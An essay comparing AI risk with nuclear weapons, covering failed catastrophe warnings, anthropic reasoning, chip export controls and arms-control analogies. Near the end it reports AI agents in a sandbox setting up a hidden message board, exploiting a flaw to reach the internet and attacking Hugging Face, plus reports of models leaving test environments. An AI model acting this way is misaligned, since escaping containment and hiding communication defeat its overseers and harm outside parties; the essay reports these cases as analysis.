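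The extinction warning is better compared with other warnings of catastrophe, but there are very few of them. They might include warnings of a burning atmosphere, the nuclear war that the Franck Report considered likely, the explosions Snow predicted, and the self-copying nanomachines that Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about in *Wired* in 2000. None of these has happened. But four such warnings in a row would all be wrong about one time in sixteen if half of all such warnings were right, and about two times in five if a fifth were right. The record is therefore good evidence only against the view that predictions of catastrophe are usually correct.

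Grady and Castro give Joy's article as an example of a fear that people later dropped. But Joy also worried about intelligent machines, and people are now debating that part of his warning. Counting the warning as a failure would assume that he was wrong about the machines.

Grady and Castro also object that alarmists always claim their case is different. This justifies asking for evidence, but a correct warning about a new kind of danger would have to make the same claim. One easily verified difference is that most of the critics in their history were outsiders, such as monks, composers, clergymen and officials, whereas some of the people most worried about AI are building it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalled that he and his colleagues had been "a little frightened" by the progress they foresaw. He added that Anthropic's latest model sometimes seemed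 to act as if it knew it was a tool.

Insiders know more, but their public statements depend on their incentives. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, a health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl company, declared leaded petrol safe at a conference. A week earlier he had written privately that he shared a colleague's concerns about it but feared that restrictions would hold back human progress. A developer that warns about its own product is at least not hiding a danger to sell it, although the warning can be good publicity.

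Insiders have been better at predicting what a technology could do than how people would respond to it. Szilard correctly predicted the nuclear chain reaction but wrongly feared that Germany would build a bomb first. OpenAI correctly described how people could misuse text that was cheap to generate, but it acted several years too early. AI researchers' fears therefore deserve more weight when they concern what a model can do than when they predict when the world will end. Willison notes that Cantrill described once causing needless panic among less technical friends.

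### Can survivors learn from having survived?

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, explains why the long record of failed predictions that the world would end is misleading. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so the history that survivors write contains too few catastrophes.

If giant asteroids hit half of 1,000 inhabited planets, and 98 per cent of the impacts kill everyone on the planet, 510 planets will still have inhabitants. Of these, 500 were never hit and 10 were hit but had survivors. If the inhabitants of the 510 planets compared their histories, they would put the chance of an impact at about 2 per cent, when it was really 50 per cent.

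Critics accept this arithmetic but argue that survival is still evidence about the risk. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whom a whole firing squad misses. The prisoner couldn't have wondered about it if he had been killed, but he should still suspect that the squad missed on purpose. To apply the same reasoning to the planets, suppose there are also 1,000 safe ones, of which only 1 per cent have an impact. About 990 of these have a clean record, compared with 500 of the dangerous kind, so people on a planet with a clean record can give odds of about two to one that it is safe. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in a 2023 post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, that under both of the main theories about reasoning from one's own existence, there is no anthropic shadow.

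The critics seem to be right that survival is evidence of safety, but in this example it only doubles the odds. Survival is also evidence only about dangers that people have already lived with. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' 200,000 years of survival to estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000, but that record provides almost no evidence about the risk from a newly invented machine.

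### If the stakes are unlimited

Sceptics have a good reply to arguments about rare but terrible harms. If the harm could be the loss of the whole human future, the rule about cost and probability seems to justify any precaution. Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, and a warning has one chance in a trillion of being right. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so we would have to spend a fortune on a warning with no evidence behind it. Someone else could then claim that the precaution has an equally tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have stopped a plague, and by the same rule we should not take it.

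This reply works against anyone who relies on the size of the stakes alone. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent and can explain why. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a precaution that cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save 80 million lives on average. The argument is then about whether 2 per cent is a fair estimate and whether the precaution would halve it, and the record of past warnings about other technologies can't answer either question.

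People can also take a warning seriously without choosing the most drastic remedy. In the 1970s scientists found that the nitrites in bacon could form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which keeps nitrosamines from forming. Bacon stayed on sale, and Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all of it was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines within a year of the start of a monitoring programme.

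## Why is AI compared with nuclear weapons?

No one can tell how dangerous AI is by counting past warnings, so many people argue from a single precedent, usually nuclear weapons. Scientists warned about the bomb before it existed, it could kill a large part of humanity, and governments eventually agreed on some limits. Some people cite the bomb as a reason to slow AI development, and others as a reason to speed it up.

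### Danger and oversight

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race so dangerous. That is a reasonable worry about some speeches, but it reads too much into the statement. The signers ranked AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority without claiming that it works like either.

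The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. To check that, we would need estimates of both risks, and even the nuclear estimate is very uncertain.

Others make the comparison because they want an international institution for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has proposed one, as have Sam Altman and others at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held up the IAEA as a guide when an interviewer raised the comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, director of the laboratory that designed the bomb, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Altman has also suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American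 nuclear plants. This proposal compares AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, since the Commission tries to prevent accidents, not the spread of weapons.

Some comparisons are between the people involved. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, identified with Leo Szilard rather than Oppenheimer and called for checks and balances. Szilard is an ambiguous model, because he campaigned for secrecy but also helped draft the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support work on a chain reaction. Amodei's job is more like Oppenheimer's, because his company builds the models he warns about.

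Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the nuclear comparison but finds it useful for drawing attention to how much power a few individuals hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees a similar concern about AI executives. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws the lesson that the scientists on such projects, not only their leaders, have real influence and are therefore responsible for what they build.

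### The case for racing

American officials have used the same history to argue for speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Officials who make this comparison treat the bomb as a race the United States was right to win, and they leave out that Germany was never close to building one.

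In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a September 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, Kluth uses Cold War ideas to argue for restraint. He contrasts three games that strategists have used to think about conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and both lose everything if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a rabbit.

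In these games, two countries each choose to slow down or race. The games differ only in how each country ranks the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival slows down | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It slows down, the rival races | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |

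In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. In Chicken, it should race only if the rival will slow down, and in Stag Hunt, it should do the same as its rival. Inspections that prove the rival has slowed down would therefore be enough to give a country reason to slow down in Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they would help only if cheating also brought a penalty.

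Kluth thinks the AI race is closer to Chicken, because the players could lose control by accident, and he hopes the United States and China can turn it into a Stag Hunt. He quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which ranks winning first and leaves out the risk of catastrophe. We can't tell from the nuclear comparison which ranking of outcomes is right, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is if both countries race. Kluth also points out that the games assume human players, whereas AI models, unlike bombs, might become players themselves.

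### "Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Amodei has also used the comparison to argue against selling advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, as the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, he told an interviewer at Davos that this was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He imagined the seller bragging that Boeing had made the casings, to mock the argument that America gains when Chinese AI runs on American hardware. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes that Nvidia and Microsoft had recently announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticizing sales by one of his own company's backers.

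Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" in April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the remark to him. Patel then tried a milder version, in which computing power is like enriched uranium, useful for good and bad purposes but still not something to send abroad. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said that Nvidia was selling "a chip that they can make themselves".

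The rest of their argument about chips was more useful. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. More chips would let Chinese companies train better models and run more copies of them, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He wanted American companies to reach each new level of hacking ability first, so they had time to fix their software.

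Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to be dangerous, and enough electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also said that half of the world's AI developers were in China, and that America would lose influence if those developers built their models for chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Patel asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips if they could manage without them. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips were better and easier to program, which somewhat supports Patel's view that the sales would help China.

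Huang returned to the subject at Stanford in May, where Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own children, which nobody would say of atomic bombs. He is right that a chip isn't a weapon. But his point that China can make its own chips is a weak reply to Amodei, because North Korea also makes its own nuclear weapons and hardly anyone would want to sell it more. The decision should depend on whether the commercial and strategic gains from selling more chips outweigh the added risk. Judging that would require an estimate of how many months the sales would take off America's lead, which a comparison with North Korea can't provide.

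Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with Chinese AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei compared the rivalry with China to the Cold War to call for talks modelled on arms limitation (Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) put "disarmament negotiations" in its headline). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November he backed three bills to tighten export controls, including one for closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. Withholding chips is compatible with negotiating, and the United States both restricted exports to the Soviet Union and signed arms treaties with it. But people who hear "nuclear weapons" in January and "Cold War" in September could reasonably be unsure whether the aim is to win the race or to end it.

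### What scholars use the comparison for

Academic writers tend to be more cautious. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She kept 43 that focused on AI's risks or governance, examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. She sorted them into four problem areas.

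| Problem area | Nuclear history studied | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Wartime secrecy, first plans for control | Secrets leak, so safety research can't wait until the last moment |
| International security | Arms races, deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| Institutions and agreements | The IAEA, arms treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to check chips than software |
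| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

Critics of nuclear-inspired policies usually say that the technologies are too different. Critics writing in AI Frontiers, for example, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed". Hatz's central finding is that much of the scholarship doesn't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely similar. She describes three uses of the comparison that still work despite the differences.

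One reason to compare AI with nuclear weapons is to borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, whose 2022 work Hatz reviews, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because a developer that feels safer releases a less mature system sooner. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions about competition, so it doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb. Someone would still have to show that AI companies behave as the model assumes.

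Scholars also use nuclear history to learn what to avoid. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studied how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that rivals would still be close behind an AI project with equally strict secrecy, so the project would have little time for safety work if it left that work until the end. Another reviewed work concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is a problem for anyone who wants both export controls and arms talks.

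The last of Hatz's three uses of the comparison is to make ambitious ideas respectable. Serious people once backed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control, so a similar proposal for AI at least has a precedent. This use is the weakest defence of the comparison of the three, because it can support any drastic plan equally well. For example, the commission that wanted to race China used the Manhattan Project as a precedent for something governments would normally consider extreme.

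Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, and a scholar who thinks nuclear history offers no lessons for AI is unlikely to write a paper drawing lessons from it. Her review therefore shows that people can use the comparison productively, but not how often it helps.

The careful use of the nuclear analogy in journals also doesn't justify using it carelessly in speeches. Hatz reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, while popular discussion often compares it to the American-Soviet arms race. In a journal article, a scholar can explain which part of nuclear history the comparison draws on, but a speaker who talks of "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" condemns the sale before anyone has described the chips. Hatz answers that politicians already use the analogy, so scholars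 should keep examining it. That is a good reason for the research, but it doesn't show that the research will change the speeches.

### Why leaders keep an analogy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used government documents and interviews with former officials to study how analogies survive criticism. The book is about the American decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with several earlier crises, and Khong found the comparison with the Korean War especially influential. In Korea, the United States had stopped a communist takeover by sending troops, but China entered the war when American forces advanced towards its border.

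According to Khong, leaders use analogies to judge what kind of situation they are in, how much is at stake and what they might do about it. They also use them to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it would be right and what could go wrong. The comparison with Korea suggested that intervention in Vietnam could work and that moving too fast would bring in China. Khong argues that this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a much heavier attack.

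George Ball, a senior State Department official, did what Neustadt and May would later recommend and listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In a memorandum of October 1964, he pointed out that in Korea, unlike in Vietnam, the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate, the South had had a stable government, and the enemy had openly invaded. His colleagues read the memorandum but kept the analogy. Khong draws on psychology to explain why, arguing that people choose a precedent for its obvious resemblances, then interpret new information to fit it and discount what doesn't.

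Sceptics reply that politicians decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. Khong's best evidence against this is that officials relied on the analogies in private, where they had less need to persuade the public. But they still had to persuade each other, and a single set of decisions can't show how often analogies cause policy. In the case of AI, listing the differences between AI and nuclear weapons may have little effect once officials already think of AI as the next Manhattan Project.

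### Can one word change people's minds?

Experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from people's existing views. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave nearly 500 people a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. Asked what the city should do, about 74 per cent of those who read about a beast suggested tougher enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others suggested social reforms.

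That gap of 18 percentage points was about twice the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same research. Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics. In a later experiment, the metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests it works by changing how people interpret what they read next. That explanation fits Khong's account of Johnson's advisers.

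Later results were weaker. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments with similar texts, added a version without a metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first experiments. With updated materials, they again found an effect, but a smaller one. A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard had put the average advantage of metaphors over literal wording at a correlation of 0.07. On the scale that the calculator reviews used, that is about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The original gap of 18 points is therefore probably larger than the usual effect of changing one word.

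Experiments on how nuclear or arms-race wording affects attitudes to AI are hard to find. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes fairly close. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of texts and answered again. Four packets each described one of two kinds of AI system in either human-like or neutral language. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. Because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in information as well as wording, it can't isolate the effect of a nuclear comparison.

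In a better test, researchers would give everyone the same facts about chip exports and also show half of them Amodei's remark about North Korea. If the remark's effect were only as large as the average metaphor's, they would need about 800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

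## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

A comparison can persuade people without being sound, so it also has to be checked against the two technologies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. *Analysis of key AI analogies* adds that no precedent closely matches AI on the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. Almost any two technologies share some features and differ in many others, so these counts are weak evidence for or against the comparison. Its soundness depends on whether AI has the features that produced the outcome in the nuclear case.

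One nuclear bomb can destroy a city because a chain reaction releases enormous energy from a few kilograms of metal. Only nine countries have the bomb, partly because that metal is hard to make and hide. AI could resemble nuclear weapons in how much harm it can do but not in how well governments can contain it, or the other way round.

### What the two technologies share

Many researchers fear that AI, like nuclear weapons, could kill people on a very large scale. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do from the energy it releases, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. The harm would come indirectly, for instance through a disease that a model helped someone design or an attack on power and water systems. Researchers need separate evidence for each route, and nuclear history can't provide it.

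The essay from Stanford's CISAC proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. The essay describes AI as a similarly complex and uncertain disruption of global systems, with disinformation and political polarisation as early signs. If that is right, governments should watch for gradual damage and strengthen those systems, as well as prepare for a single sudden event. The comparison isn't reassuring, since a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions. It also fits disinformation, which may do its damage over years, better than an attack on a power grid, which could do its damage in a day.

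Both technologies are dual-use, but Klyman and Piliero argue that the line between peaceful and military use is much clearer for nuclear technology. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from its spent fuel, so the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy while trying to keep them from obtaining either. An AI system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

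The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than some comparisons with AI suggest. Plutonium can be used in bombs, but France also extracts it to make fuel for its power stations, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line is, and that the thresholds came from political, legal and technical negotiation. Governments could negotiate a line for AI too, but nuclear negotiators had physical quantities to measure, such as the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample. The obvious measure for AI is the amount of computing used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the harm the model can do.

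Rivalry between states is another similarity, but it may not lead to the same kind of stability. Kluth notes that rivals who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can settle into a stable pattern, as the superpowers did with deterrence, but he doubts that anything about AI is stable enough for that. Deterrence also depends on threatening to retaliate against an attack, but training a better model is not an attack, and the threat cannot prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory.

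In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby uses nuclear history to suggest that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilising. The United States dropped its two atomic bombs when no other country had any, which fits his argument, but this is a single case and it happened during a war. A balance between two countries also does not address the danger that neither can control its own AI systems.

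Scientists involved in both technologies gave early warnings. Szilard knew that counting the neutrons released by each fission would test his warning, and laboratories made that measurement within months. AI researchers can show that a model finds flaws in software, but they have no measurement that would show whether a later model would escape human control, so their warnings have weaker support than his. The AI warnings do give governments time to prepare, but the physicists of 1939 also had some time, and their plan for secrecy failed when one laboratory refused to take part.

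### Weighing plutonium and copying a file

Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. They do it much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

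Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. A model made up of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in a little over two hours. The thief could then make as many copies as he likes, whereas 8 kilograms of stolen plutonium is enough for about one bomb.

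Soviet spies stole the design of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, however, has the finished product and needs only a computer to run it. Klyman and Piliero add that companies' safeguards offer little protection after a theft, because anyone who has the model can cheaply remove them by training it a little further.

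AI therefore has to be controlled earlier, by guarding the weights or by not training the model at all. The contrast with plutonium is weaker while the weights are only on the developer's computers. Anthropic could withdraw access to Claude Mythos Preview because nobody outside the company had the weights. A few copies in known places may be no harder to guard than a plutonium plant, but if the weights leak even once, the developer can't get them back.

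### Are chips the new uranium?

Some people who want to control AI look to chips instead, since nobody can train an advanced model without large numbers of them. Klyman and Piliero call this the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University disagree. They argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that AI lacks an "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others, though they accept that chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. According to Foreign Affairs, the United States has roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has around 10 per cent.

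Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons why this won't last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. They contrast this with nuclear technology's "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". That contrast is too strong, since many countries have uranium ore but most of them lack a plant to enrich it. Chips are similar, because silicon is common but very few factories can turn it into advanced chips.

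The comparison fails at other points.

| | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Detectors can often pick it up | None |
| Civilian uses | Few, mostly in reactors and research | Many, in most industries |
| Working life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips replace them |
| After one use | A bomb destroys it | The same chips can train another model |
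| Minimum amount needed | Set by physics | Falls as algorithms improve |

A border guard with a radiation detector may notice smuggled plutonium, though heavy shielding can hide it. A crate of AI chips looks like any other crate of electronics. A large data centre is easier to find because it uses as much electricity as a town, but the same chips spread over fifty ordinary buildings would attract little attention.

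Export controls on advanced chips do more harm to civilians than controls on highly enriched uranium. Nearly all power stations run without highly enriched uranium, so a country that can't buy it loses very little. Without advanced chips, a country may fall behind in weather forecasting, medical research and film-making, which gives it stronger reasons to evade the controls. Huang had a point here, since chips have far more legitimate buyers than uranium, and smugglers can pose as them.

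In the long run, the most important difference between plutonium and chips is in the minimum amount needed. A bomb-maker can't reduce the critical mass of plutonium to a few grams. But suppose it takes 10,000 chips to train a dangerous model today, and better algorithms halve that number each year. After ten years it would take about ten chips, and a rule that covered only large data centres would miss them.

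A stolen model needs far fewer chips from the start, because running a model takes much less computing than training it. Nvidia's H200, the chip that Amodei didn't want sold to China, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s fit in one server and can together hold the trillion-number model described above. Even strict chip controls couldn't stop a determined group from getting that many.

Chip controls can still limit how many copies run at once. A thousand separate copies of that model would need about 8,000 chips, which is why Patel worried about the difference between a thousand automated hackers and a million. Chip controls can also delay training of the next model. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls give a country a "window of time" before its competitors catch up, and say the question is what to do with it. Those are good reasons to control chips, but controls on plutonium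 and highly enriched uranium can do much more, because a country that gets neither can't build a bomb.

### A technology with many uses, built by companies

Horowitz and Kahn object more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Most uses of AI are commercial, and even armies mainly want it for tasks such as planning and maintenance. They also describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's value is continuous, so a slightly better model brings a slightly greater advantage.

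If Horowitz and Kahn are right about this, losing one model to a rival is less of a disaster than letting a country get the bomb. But a rule would also be harder to write, because a nuclear test is a visible event that can trigger sanctions, whereas no single moment marks when a model has become too good at hacking. They accept that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could give its first owner a lasting lead, though they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven".

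Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology industry, turned the nuclear comparison against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who uses it himself. In March 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the American military after refusing to give up limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei claims, a private company can't expect to decide how governments use it, any more than a private maker of nuclear weapons could. In a passage on Gruber's website (2026), Thompson writes that, to the extent that AI is on the level of nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military."

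Patel rejects the comparison behind that argument. Web Directions' *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* summarises his essay as arguing that AI is more like industrialisation, and that governments should regulate specific destructive uses without controlling the whole technology. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, he said the bomb is a self-contained technology with an obvious offensive use, while industrialisation was a broad process of growth and automation, with no "one machine that is the industrial revolution".

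Patel also compared computing power with enriched uranium when he argued with Huang. This is consistent with his wanting to stop his own government from taking over AI, since he can want that and still want to keep chips from a rival government. Bhaskar Chakravorti takes nearly the opposite view in Foreign Policy (2026). He prefers the nuclear comparison to the Industrial Revolution because, he argues, AI has similar systemic risks and similarly inadequate institutions. Amodei has used both comparisons in one sentence, comparing AI with nuclear weapons for its effect on geopolitics and with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on the economy and society.

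For most of what AI does, Patel's comparison with industrialisation seems the better one. Regulating every chatbot like a warhead would be absurd and would give governments enormous power over ordinary work. The comparison is weaker as support for regulating only destructive uses. A steel mill that switches to making guns needs different machinery and workers, which inspectors can find, but an AI model can write both invoices and software exploits with the same weights. Industrialisation also took generations, so governments had time to learn from accidents and pass laws.

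Most AI developers are companies, and they decide for themselves who gets their models. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Private firms also worked on the first atomic bombs, and DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium, but the government was their only customer and decided who got the product. Gibbons points out that AI companies make money by spreading their models widely, while armies spend heavily to keep warheads in one place. She adds that voters choose a president and Congress can remove one, but AI executives answer to investors.

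Private ownership can make AI easier to control than nuclear weapons in one way, because the American government can pass laws that bind OpenAI and Anthropic, while no country can pass laws that bind another country's nuclear forces. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than making international agreements and should come first. Domestic rules won't bind foreign developers, though, and companies will object that the rules let those developers overtake them.

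### No event has settled the danger

Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs similarly argues that AI has had no such event. According to the Russian text on Minval, reports that models from four companies had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission caused alarm in Washington. But the reports were ambiguous, few people could connect them with their own lives, and no large-scale harm followed, so they were unlikely to produce the lasting political pressure that strong oversight needs.

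We can't infer from this difference how dangerous AI is. In July 1945 the atomic bomb already existed, though nobody had yet seen one destroy a city. But without a comparable event, people who disagree about AI lack shared evidence, and one side can treat an incident as a warning while the other treats it as a minor fault.

Hiroshima also led to less arms control than the argument suggests. The Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 22 years. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial test ban came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. So a frightening near miss can push governments to act, which is a hopeful precedent for AI, although the leaders of 1962 already knew what they had avoided.

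The same Foreign Affairs article argues that people who want to copy nuclear governance overrate its success. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the article, gives its examples. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and the threat of losing military aid. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Four countries that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure got it.

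The list also includes Israeli air strikes that destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. That claim is doubtful for Iraq, because its secret programme of the 1980s continued after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The main point, that high costs and a protector's pressure held many countries back, is still sound. But if AI keeps getting cheaper, cost will restrain fewer of them.

### A bomb does not act on its own

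A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, as one nearly did in North Carolina, but it can't plan. American officials use the word "surety" for keeping warheads safe, secure and under control, which means guarding against thieves, faults and disobedient officers. A coded lock works partly because the bomb can't try to get around it.

Gibbons uses an incident from July 2026 to show why the same task is harder with AI. OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It had given them a task that the task's designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then used a weakness in the system to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task.

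Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, argues that an AI system with an ordinary task may try to gain control because power is useful for almost any goal, according to *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA. The paper also cites experts who see little hard evidence that AI endangers human existence and think nuclear parallels distract from more realistic problems, such as AI failing while it runs national infrastructure.

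The July incident supports part of Hinton's argument, because the agents broke out to complete a task that people had given them. It does not show that they wanted power for its own sake, or that they could have kept it against people trying to stop them. Still, no warhead has ever done anything comparable. Most methods for guarding warheads were designed for dangers that come from people or faulty parts, but anyone guarding AI has to consider what the system itself might do.

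### Inferring danger, and inferring safety

The evidence that AI is dangerous has to come from AI itself, for example from tests of what models can do and from incidents like the one in July. Inferring the danger from AI's resemblance to nuclear weapons is the first of two opposite mistakes people make with this comparison. Both technologies are dual-use, states compete over both, and both have worried scientists, but the bomb was destructive because of the chain reaction. Satellites and aircraft are also dual-use and the subject of rivalry between states, and nobody concludes from this that they could end civilisation.

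The second mistake is to infer that AI is safe because the comparison fails. A rough formula separates the two questions:

risk of catastrophe = chance that a model could cause one × chance that controls fail

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some future model could cause a catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that controls on it fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that model weights, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy, and that this raises the chance of controls failing to 50 per cent. This difference weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it raises the risk to 2.5 per cent.

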